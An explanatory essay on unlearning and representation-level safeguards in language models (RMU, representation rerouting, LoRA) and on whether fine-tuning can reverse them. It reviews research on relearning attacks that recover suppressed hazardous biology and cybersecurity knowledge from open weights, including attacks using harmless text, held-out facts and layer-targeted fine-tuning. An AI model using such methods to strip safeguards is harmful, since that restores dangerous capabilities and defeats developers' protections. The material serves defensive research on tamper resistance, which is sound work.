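# Whether preserving capability leaves representation-level safeguards easy to reverse

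## Safeguards trained into representations, and the claim that they reverse easily

A large language model is a program that predicts text. To stop one from helping someone build a biological weapon, developers can filter what users type and what the model returns, or train the model to refuse. They can also change how the model processes dangerous material internally, in the hope that it can no longer use that material at all. Safeguards of this last kind are called representation-level safeguards. Developers usually also train the model to keep its other abilities, such as its knowledge of ordinary biology.

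One argument is that preserving a model's other capabilities defeats the safeguard. If training leaves the model almost unchanged, the dangerous knowledge is probably still in it, and anyone able to retrain the model can recover that knowledge quickly. On this view, a lasting safeguard has to damage some of the model's other capabilities.

### Weights, layers and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output and are fixed once training ends. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses its own weights to transform them and mix in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into probabilities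 for the next token.

A representation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. It depends on the input text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on representations to see what information they carry, such as which answer to an exam question is correct. A probe sometimes finds the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Much of the dispute over safeguards is about this difference between the information a model contains and what its output shows.

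Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. At each step, the training program measures the model's error (the loss) on a few examples, calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

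W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have about 49,000 when r = 2. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and use the result like any other model.

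LoRA serves both sides here. Developers can install a safeguard with it, and it lowers the price of taking a safeguard off.

### Why the owner of the weights matters

Some companies keep their model weights on their own servers and let users reach the model only through an interface. Others publish the weights, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model on any data and run it without the developer's filters, including separate guard models that screen text before it reaches the user. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that once the weights are public, a safeguard added after the main training run has to survive adversarial fine-tuning.

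This is why *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper-resistant training and unlearning algorithms among the technical safeguards for open-weight models, which it sorts by stage of the model's life. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses "tamper resistance" to mean preventing attackers who have access to the weights from removing a safeguard. In practice, tamper resistance is a matter of degree. An attacker with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything, so it is more useful to ask how much of each the attacker needs. A successful attack of this sort is called relearning, the recovery of suppressed knowledge or behaviour through later fine-tuning.

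Testing a model with prompts alone will not show how well its safeguards withstand attacks on its weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give the example of Meta, whose reported safety testing before the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no attacks on the weights, even though Meta planned to release them. The same concern applies to closed models whose provider sells fine-tuning as a service, and to models whose weights leak.

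### What to forget and what to keep

Unlearning methods generally use two datasets. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants the model to lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. A retain loss is a term in the training objective that penalises change on the retain set.

How clearly the forget and retain sets can be separated depends on the problem. In a privacy case, the developer may know exactly which documents to forget, and everything else is retain data. Hazardous knowledge has no such clear boundary. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a forget set for biosecurity from research papers and one for cybersecurity from documents on GitHub. They also collected retain sets from neighbouring subjects, but used Wikitext, a general set of Wikipedia articles, because training on closely related data tended to restore what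 the model had just unlearned. A retain set of this kind is only a sample of what the developer hopes to protect. The material in an introductory virology course falls between the two sets, so neither set determines whether the model should forget or retain it.

A developer may try to suppress a behaviour or a body of knowledge. Refusal training targets behaviour: the model learns to decline but can still produce the harmful answer, and a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, may get past the refusal. Unlearning aims to remove the underlying knowledge, so that a jailbroken model would have nothing useful to give. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines unlearning to cover both cases. The updated system should no longer "exhibit or retain" the knowledge or behaviours in the forget data, while its performance on unrelated tasks stays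 the same. Not exhibiting something is a very different standard from not retaining it, and questioning the model mainly tests the first.

Representation-level safeguards are meant to change how a model represents harmful text internally, not just whether it refuses. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the representations of hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. Li and colleagues first presented it in a somewhat different form under the name CUT. Representation rerouting (RR), from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), makes the representations of harmful text orthogonal to those the original model computed. Both methods add a retain loss to keep the representations of ordinary text unchanged.

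Zou and colleagues designed RR against harmful behaviour. Their forget set, which they call the circuit breaker set, contains harmful responses, and their retain set includes ordinary conversations and requests that only look harmful. Others have since used RR to unlearn biology, so whether it targets behaviour or knowledge depends as much on the data as on the method. Li and colleagues recommended unlearning mainly to providers of closed models and stated that their method does not prevent relearning in open ones, a limitation that the closeness argument could explain.

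### How researchers measure knowledge and capability

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions about precursors to dangerous material and closely related topics, so that the benchmark would not provide dangerous instructions. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that the public release has 3,668. Much of the work on relearning uses only the biology part, WMDP-Bio.

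A low WMDP score indicates a successful safeguard only if the model still works. WMDP is usually scored by taking whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so even a model that can produce only gibberish will score near 25%. Researchers therefore also report general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, some of which (virology, computer security) are very close to what the safeguard is meant to suppress. A model could do respectably on it by picking letters, even if it couldn't write a paragraph. MT-Bench grades the model's answers in a conversation of several turns, so it also tests fluency, and Che and colleagues give it half the weight in their overall measure of usefulness for that reason.

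*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on these pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the others. Because the authors don't exist, the researchers know exactly where the model's knowledge of them came from. They can also train a comparison model that never saw the authors to be forgotten, which approximates how a model would behave without that knowledge. Training such a comparison model would be hard for virology knowledge in a large commercial model.

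### The closeness argument

The argument that safeguards trained into representations reverse easily is spread across the unlearning literature. It has four premises, the last of which is also the conclusion.

1. A retain loss keeps the safeguarded model close to the original.
2. A model close to the original still holds the suppressed knowledge.
3. Knowledge that a model still holds comes back with little fine-tuning.
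4. So durable resistance requires moving the model further away, which costs capability.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, come nearest to stating that preserving capability leaves safeguards easy to reverse. Working with image classifiers, they link an unlearned model's resistance to reversal with the distance between its weights and the original ones, and they propose training methods that increase that distance. They do not say that increasing it must reduce capability. In their view, an ideal method would lose no accuracy. The claim that capability must fall needs separate evidence.

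Whether premise 1 holds depends on what "close" means. The retention loss in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) keeps the updated model close to a reference model on the retain set, but two models can agree on every retain example and differ on the forget set. They can even agree on every input and have very different weights. For example, attention multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys, so multiplying the query weights by eight and dividing the key weights by eight leaves the products unchanged. Evidence against premise 1 would therefore be a model with low retain loss and intact general abilities whose weights, or whose representations of hazardous text, have moved a long way. Which of these distances matters depends on the rest of the argument. If resistance to reversal comes from distance between weights, then finding that representations of Wikipedia articles barely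 changed is weak evidence that the safeguard is easy to reverse.

To refute premise 2, a critic would have to produce a close model from which the knowledge has been removed. Showing that the model fails to answer questions isn't enough, because a model whose knowledge is only hidden would fail too. Li and colleagues used a better test, training linear probes on the representations of unlearned models, though a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. Rosati and colleagues set the strictest standard, which requires that no decoder of any kind can predict the right answer from the representation better than someone who knows only how often each answer occurs. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoid the problem by using tiny two-layer networks that learn logical rules. In these networks, one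 can see directly from the weights whether unlearning removed a rule or only inhibited its expression.

Premise 3 risks becoming true by definition. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) recommends retraining attacks to evaluate whether a model has retained knowledge. This is a reasonable practical test, but if we use quick recovery to establish that a model retained knowledge, we can't also count it as evidence that retained knowledge recovers quickly. Testing the premise requires a separate measure of retention. A model that clearly retains the knowledge by that measure but takes a long time to relearn it would be evidence against the premise.

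If a model that never had the knowledge learned it as fast as an unlearned model recovers it, that would weaken the case for premise 3 without contradicting it, because recovery would then look like ordinary learning. Barez and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep. The natural control is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues chose small image classifiers partly because training such a control was feasible at that scale.

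Slow recovery also needs checking, since *Not All Change Is Damage* points out that a model may resist relearning only because it has become worse at learning anything. Plasticity, the ability to learn new and legitimate tasks through fine-tuning, is one of the capabilities a safeguard can reduce, and neither MMLU nor MT-Bench measures it.

Premise 4 contains two claims that could fail separately. One is that a safeguarded model must be far from the original to resist relearning. Evidence against this would be a model that stays near the original but resists relearning for longer than one much further away, or two models at equal distance with very different resistance. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that which weights move matters more than how far they move. They also warn that comparisons can mislead, because random damage can move a model far from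 the original, and a badly damaged model may appear to resist relearning because it can no longer do much of anything.

The other claim is that distance reduces capability. A counterexample would be a model that withstands long and varied fine-tuning attacks while keeping its MMLU and MT-Bench scores and its plasticity. TOFU can't settle this alone, and *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) explains why for models that handle images as well as text. When a model learned the unwanted knowledge through fine-tuning, the copy from before that fine-tuning lacks the knowledge and has lost nothing else. When a model learned it in its main training run, along with everything else it learned there, no such copy is available.

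## How retain losses keep a model close to the original

The first premise of the closeness argument is that a retain loss keeps a model close to the original. Whether it does depends on what the loss compares. RR and RMU compare representations, and many other unlearning methods compare outputs, but the usual retain terms do not compare weights.

### Representation rerouting step by step

RR training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other through LoRA adapters. At each step, the program runs a batch of harmful text and a batch of harmless text through each copy and records the representations at chosen layers. Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20.

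On the harmful text, the program computes the rerouting loss:

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_orig, h_new))

Here h_orig is the frozen copy's representation and h_new is the trained copy's. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss falls to zero as the two representations approach right angles and stays there if the angle widens further.

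On the harmless text, the program computes the retain loss, which is the L2 distance between the two representations:

L_r = ‖h_orig − h_new‖₂

This retain loss depends on both the length and the direction of a vector. The rerouting loss depends only on direction, and Zou and colleagues noticed that the representations of harmful text often grew much longer during training, though the loss did not require it.

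The total loss is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r. The two coefficients change over the run, and the example schedule that Zou and colleagues published is

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3-8B they set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps, which gives these values:

| Point in training | Step t | Rerouting coefficient c_s | Retain coefficient c_r |
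|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | α = 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 75 | 3α/4 = 7.5 | α/4 = 2.5 |
| End | 150 | α/2 = 5 | α/2 = 5 |

The coefficients always add up to α, and the retain coefficient only catches up at the very end.

Starting with a retain coefficient of zero may sound reckless, but at that point there is nothing to correct. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so the trained copy is identical to the original and the distance between their representations is zero on every text. The retain loss can only act once rerouting has disturbed something. (Strictly, the rerouting loss gives no push at that point either. The cosine is at its maximum of 1, where its slope is zero, so presumably rounding errors get training started.)

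The contents of the retain set also matter. For Llama-3, which already refuses many harmful requests, Zou and colleagues added examples of correct refusals to the retain set. Without these examples, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time instead of 2.5%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

### RMU and the choice of layers

RMU gives hazardous text a fixed destination instead. Before training, the program draws a random vector u of length 1 with no negative entries, and keeps it for the whole run. Li and colleagues then minimise

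L = ‖h_new − c·u‖² on the forget set + α·‖h_new − h_orig‖² on the retain set

averaged over tokens. The number c sets how long the target vector is, and α is the retain coefficient, which stays constant. According to Li and colleagues, large activations in an early layer make it hard for later layers to process the text.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. This α is much larger than RR's 5, but the two terms of the loss also differ greatly in size. If the representation of a hazardous text started at zero, the forget term would begin at 6.5², or about 42. Moving a harmless representation by only 0.19 would add as much to the loss. As in RR, the retain term is zero at the first step.

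Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer ℓ and update only the weights of layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the updated layers and c independently to control how localised the change is.

Whether RMU works depends heavily on the target layer. Dang and colleagues tried every layer of Zephyr-7B from the third onwards, and with c = 6.5 RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at later ones. There, the representations of hazardous text were already longer than 6.5 and their length didn't change during training, so the forget loss never converged. This may also be why Zou and colleagues couldn't get the RMU loss to converge on Llama-3 when they used it in place of the cosine loss.

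Dang and colleagues' fix, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the original representation's length. At layer 7, it cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.7% to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU. But it also cut MMLU accuracy more, from 58.1% to 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for ordinary RMU. Raising c in ordinary RMU had a similar effect, including a significant drop on MMLU. All these runs used the retain loss, so it limits the damage to general capability but doesn't prevent it entirely.

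### Retain terms that compare outputs

Many unlearning methods apply the retain term to the model's predictions instead. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) describes two common choices, cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and pairs each with four forget losses to make eight baselines.

Cross-entropy is the loss of ordinary language-model training. For each token in the retain text it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the new model's probabilities with the original's across all possible next tokens:

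KL(p_orig ‖ p_new) = Σ p_orig · log(p_orig / p_new)

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses the divergence in this direction because it penalises the new model for giving a low probability to tokens that had a high probability under the original.

The cross-entropy and KL terms can move in opposite directions. Suppose the original model gives "cell" a probability of 60%, "tissue" 30% and a third word 10%, and the retain text continues with "cell". If unlearning raises "cell" to 90% and cuts the other two to 5% each, cross-entropy improves from 0.51 to 0.11, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.36, which counts as damage. *GRIP* (2026) draws the same distinction, explaining that a KL term keeps the model's behaviour on the retain set close to the original's, while cross-entropy only keeps it close to the labels.

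Cross-entropy also differs from the other terms in starting above zero, because no model predicts text perfectly. KL starts at zero, and so does the squared difference in log-probabilities that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses as an alternative. Cross-entropy therefore trains the model further on the retain set from the first step, and can move it away from the original.

A retain term usually helps a model keep what it isn't meant to forget. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to make models forget claims from scientific papers, using methods with and without a cross-entropy retain term. Models trained without the term lost more of what they were supposed to keep, and some also scored noticeably lower on general benchmarks.

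One of their runs, though, shows that a model trained with a retain term can improve on the retain data and still lose capability elsewhere. They trained Llama-3-8B to forget medical claims, updating all its weights with the retain term and a forget loss called negative preference optimisation. The model's overlap with the reference answers rose from 80 to 87 on one retain set and from 90 to 98 on the other, but its MMLU score fell from 64.8% to 47.3%.

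### Three kinds of closeness

Two models can be close in their outputs, their representations, or their weights. Models with close outputs give similar probabilities for the same text, and models with close representations compute similar vectors at a given layer. Weight distance measures how close the weights are, and it is the only one of the three measures that doesn't depend on the text used for the comparison.

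None of these guarantees another, and a network with two weights is enough to show it:

y = w₂·w₁·x

In the model y = w₂·w₁·x, the intermediate value w₁·x stands for the representation. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, then y = 6x. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 gives weights of 20 and 0.3, and the output is still 6x for every x. But the weights have moved by √(18² + 2.7²), or about 18.2, which is about five times the length of the original weight vector, and the representation is ten times as large. Identical outputs therefore don't guarantee similar weights or representations. Large networks also allow rescalings that leave the output unchanged, such as scaling up the queries in attention and scaling down the keys.

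With w₁ back at 2, changing w₂ from 3 to 300 leaves the representation unchanged but moves the weights by 297 and makes the output a hundred times larger. Keeping the weights close doesn't guarantee that the representation or output stays close either. If w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 100, then y = x. Raising w₁ to 0.03 moves the weights by only 0.02 but triples both the representation and the output.

Full-size models give some evidence of the same thing. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained a safeguard against jailbreaks with two retain terms, one on representations at a middle layer and a KL term on outputs. They then removed each term in turn on Mistral-7B. Without the representation term, the model scored 3.07 points below the undefended model on MT-Bench, which is marked out of 10. Without the KL term, it scored 5.34 points below, and its refusal rate on harmless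 questions that look dangerous rose by 92 percentage points. So neither term could replace the other. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since almost any change to the settings made the model worse in some way.

Wertheizer and colleagues also found that small differences in weights can greatly affect a model's answers. At their usual learning rate, the entries of LoRA's B matrix averaged about 0.0024 in Mistral-7B, compared with 0.0006 in other models, and Mistral garbled 30% to 100% of its answers to harmless prompts. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter brought the weights back to the usual size and stopped the garbling.

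### What each retain loss holds fixed

The retain losses in RR and RMU keep the model's representations close to the original model's, while a KL loss keeps its outputs close. Cross-entropy trains the model to predict the retain text well, whether or not the original model would have made the same predictions. All of these losses apply only to the retain set.

None of these retain losses requires the model's weights to stay close to the original's. Li and colleagues describe their method in the introduction as regularising towards the original model's weights on harmless data, but their formula compares activations.

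A retain loss leaves training free to change how a model represents other inputs, as a single linear layer illustrates. If training changes the layer's weight matrix by ΔW, the representation of an input x moves by ΔW·x. If a direction n is perpendicular to every input in the retain set, training can add v·nᵀ to the matrix for a vector v of any size. The retain loss stays at zero because nᵀx = 0 for every retain input, but the change affects any input that has a component along n. This is how a safeguard can move the representations of hazardous text a long way without disturbing harmless text. With a large and varied retain set, there may be no direction perpendicular to every input, only some along which a change raises the retain loss slightly.

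### What LoRA and frozen layers add

Other parts of the training recipe do more than the retain loss to keep the weights close to the original. RMU at layer 7 changes only layers 5, 6 and 7 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so the weights in the other 29 stay the same. Zou and colleagues put LoRA adapters only in layers 0 to 20 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers.

Freezing the later layers also ties representations to outputs. If the last trained layer produces the same representations of a text as before, the frozen layers after it will turn them into the same output. Wertheizer and colleagues put adapters in every layer and compared representations only in the middle of the model, which may be why their method also needs a KL term.

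LoRA restricts the rank of the change that training can make, but not its size. Even a rank-1 change can be arbitrarily large. Zou and colleagues chose LoRA because it made training more stable and preserved more of the model's abilities.

Short training does limit how far the weights move. Dang and colleagues ran RMU for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Their optimiser, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so few weights could move much more than 0.025 from their original values. The same limit would apply without the retain loss, and the model could then lose much of its general ability even though its weights stayed close to the original. Researchers have to measure how far safeguarded models actually move.

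### The capability scores of RR models

Zou and colleagues report that RR reduces capability very little. Llama-3-8B fell from 8.05 to 8.00 on MT-Bench and from 68.8 to 68.3 on Open LLM, an average of six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Mistral-7B fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on MT-Bench and stayed at 65.4 on Open LLM.

Some changes don't show in the averages. Llama-3's score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 78.6 to 76.8, while its score on another of the six tests rose slightly. It also refused more harmless requests. When Zou and colleagues gave the models 500 such requests taken from real conversations, refusals rose from 11 (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%).

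Wertheizer and colleagues later compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on MT-Bench: the original, the RR model that Zou and colleagues released, and an RR model they retrained from the official recipe. They used Llama-3 as the judge, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| | Original | Released RR model | Retrained RR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 6.44 | 7.20 | 6.24 |
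| Responses with invented extra turns | 0 of 160 | 120 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | 36 of 160 | 140 of 160 | 34 of 160 |

Wertheizer and colleagues trace the released model's high MT-Bench score to a configuration error. The model has the wrong stop setting, so it often continues past the end of its answer and invents further turns of the conversation. In one coding example, the original and the released model gave the same initial answer, but the judge gave the original 5 out of 10 and the released model, with its invented exchange, 9. The retrained model has the correct setting and scores slightly below the original, as one would expect after adding a safeguard. It's unclear whether the same error affected the 8.00 that Zou and colleagues reported, but comparisons that rely on the released model's MT-Bench score are suspect.

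More seriously, the retrained model garbled 77% of its answers on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Its refusal rate there fell by 48.6 percentage points, which would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only refusals. These results should be read with some caution, because Wertheizer and colleagues were testing RR as a rival to their own method, and for the Mistral version they give a garbling rate of 22% in one place and 83% in another. Still, an RR model is meant to break down on harmful text, and it plausibly also breaks down on harmless text that resembles it. MT-Bench contains few such prompts, so its scores would barely reflect the problem.

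### How far the first premise holds

A retain loss generally keeps a model close to the original on text that resembles the retain set, as long as closeness is measured by whatever the loss compares. It does so less reliably on text more similar to the forget set. After Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with Wikitext as the retain set, MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1% and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 7.10, but scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply.

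RR and RMU both aim to change a model's representations of hazardous text, so on that text the representations do not stay close to the original's. The weights may well stay close, but mostly because training is short and many layers are frozen.

A low retain loss or a good MMLU score is weak evidence that the suppressed knowledge is still in the model. The frozen layers are better evidence. RMU changes only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so any hazardous knowledge stored in the other 29 is still there. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, for this reason, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

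## What counts as easy reversal

If the layers that RMU does not change still hold hazardous knowledge, fine-tuning may make that knowledge usable again. But fine-tuning can also teach a model things it never knew, and the model ends up answering the same questions in either case. Researchers have to distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge to test the second premise of the closeness argument, that a model close to the original still holds the suppressed knowledge.

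### Relearning and learning anew

Relearning can use any data. It requires only that the original model had the knowledge and that the safeguarded model fails to show it until fine-tuning brings it back. This definition leaves open where the recovered answers came from. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, use a narrower one: they speak of relearning only when the fine-tuning data could not have taught the answers. (They are not the group that introduced LoRA.)

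Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, draw the same line between eliciting a capability and teaching one. Their measure adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model did on each example when it first saw it than the finished model does on new examples:

EDL = Σ [loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples]

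The result, in bits, estimates how much the model learned from the training data that it can use elsewhere. In an invented example with four-option questions, guessing gives a loss of 2 bits per question. Suppose the loss stays at 2 bits for the first 20 examples, then drops to 0.2 bits and remains there. The EDL is 20 × 1.8 = 36 bits. On 157 new questions, training reduces the total loss by 157 × 1.8, or about 283 bits. If the questions are unrelated, 36 bits of learned information can't account for this reduction, so most of the answers must already have been in the model. This reasoning fails for skills, because a few examples can reveal a rule, such as how to add, that answers any number of new questions.

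### A control that never saw the data

The most direct test is to give the same fine-tuning to the unlearned model and a control trained without the forget set. If the unlearned model then does better, it must have kept something from the forget set. The comparison may underestimate what it kept, because unlearning can also damage a model and slow its learning.

For hazardous biology, such a control would require repeating a language model's main training run on filtered data, so most experiments instead fine-tune on data that shouldn't be able to teach the answers.

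| Fine-tuning data | Could the data teach the tested answers? | What recovery shows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | Yes | Little, unless the model recovers faster than a control |
| Part of the forget set, with tests on the rest | Not if the facts are independent | The untaught facts were still in the model |
| Related harmless text | Perhaps, by inference | Surviving knowledge, if the text alone doesn't teach the answers |
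| The retain set | Only where it overlaps with the forget set | Surviving knowledge, if there is no overlap |
| Unrelated text | No | Surviving knowledge, or a return of general fluency |

Security depends on how much effort an attacker needs to get a working model, whether the model recovers the old knowledge or learns it again. An attacker who has the forget set will use it. But if a model that never had the knowledge can learn it with as little effort, no unlearning method could have increased that effort by erasing knowledge alone.

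### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a strict definition of removal. If unlearning removes a model's knowledge that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's weights should differ only by chance from those of a model that had originally learned 1949.

Nobody can check directly whether unlearning has removed facts from a model or only made the model withhold them, so researchers test this by fine-tuning. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, split the set into five parts of 157 facts each, fine-tune the unlearned model on four parts and test it on the fifth. The fine-tuning undoes any general tendency to withhold these facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in the fifth part, because they are independent of those in the other four.

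They ran the test mainly on Llama-3-8B, using three methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set), and training on wrong answers. Three datasets covered knowledge from the model's main training run. These were the years of historical events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. A fourth contained random birthdays for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

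Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part divided by the original model's, after both have had the same fine-tuning. On the three datasets of older knowledge, it was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered because it counts lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge was still there. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

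The knowledge often survived without a retain loss, too. On the historical events, Deeb and Roger weakened RMU's retain coefficient until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still brought back most of the held-out years. This matters for the closeness argument, according to which knowledge survives because of the retain loss, since weakening that loss ruined the model's other abilities without removing the knowledge.

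The results were different for the birthdays dataset, where RMU again had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%. This is also the only dataset with a proper control. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so gradient difference and training on wrong answers seem to have removed nearly everything the test could detect.

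In an earlier version of the experiment, fine-tuning did recover the birthdays, but the dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays. Deeb and Roger corrected the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates. They suspect that facts a model learns in a short fine-tuning run are stored more shallowly and are easier to erase. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU will make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from the main training run, although Deeb and Roger have only one dataset of this kind.

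They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the layers holding the facts unchanged. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

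### Harmless text that brings knowledge back

Hu and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs any hazardous data. In their TOFU experiment, they made the small model Phi-1.5 forget ten authors, fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each, and then asked it for the authors' other books. The attack succeeded 40% of the time after 30 steps but only 20% after 60, because the model had begun to repeat the titles in its new training data. A Phi-1.5 that had seen only the fine-tuning questions never produced a correct title. That control is slightly too weak, since it had seen none of TOFU's other authors either, but a model is unlikely to guess a title like "Le Petit Sultan".

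For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the researchers fine-tuned on public articles and general background paragraphs, using a language model to filter out any passage that contained an answer. GPT-4 rated the quality of written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after fine-tuning on the harmless text. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for TOFU because there was no control and GPT-4 could have given high ratings to fluent but wrong answers.

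The effect depended heavily on how closely the text related to the forgotten subject. An unlearned model scored 24.7% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Relevant English text raised the score to 47.8% and relevant German text raised it to 43.8%, while gibberish left it nearly unchanged at 25.1%.

In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it forget the pair. Unlearning made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, and fine-tuning on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back. Recovery reached 100% after 17 steps when the pair had appeared seven times per list, but there was no recovery when it had appeared once per list.

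In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the topic of the fine-tuning text is what matters. They re-examined a benchmark that ranked fine-tuning texts by relevance and found that the more relevant sets were often larger, so models had trained on them for more steps. Most of the advantage disappeared when they equalized the steps and scored each model at its best point. On Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

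They then tested topic and sentence form separately, using TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors recovered no names. Fine-tuning on questions of the form "What is the full name of the author born in..." quickly recovered them, even though these questions were about different authors, taken from the retain set. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, so restoring that phrasing also restored the names.

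The retain set can therefore help recover forgotten facts even though it contains none of them, because it can supply the right phrasing. Rephrasing the forget set may prevent this. When Yoon and colleagues rephrased it in many ways before unlearning, the same fine-tuning recovered no names after 50 unlearning steps. The model also scored higher on the retain set, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16. Both scores are low, but resistance to reversal and preservation improved together, which we would not expect from the fourth premise.

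### Right letters and bad answers

RMU gave Hu and colleagues more trouble than the other methods. They tested Zephyr-7B in two ways, by the answer option it found most likely and by GPT-4's rating of its written answers:

| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 0.31 | 1.89 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.48 | 2.24 |
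| After fine-tuning that exploited knowledge of the altered layer | 0.40 | 4.84 |

Ordinary fine-tuning recovered about 83% of the multiple-choice accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 9% of the quality of the written answers. Most of those answers were still a single token repeated.

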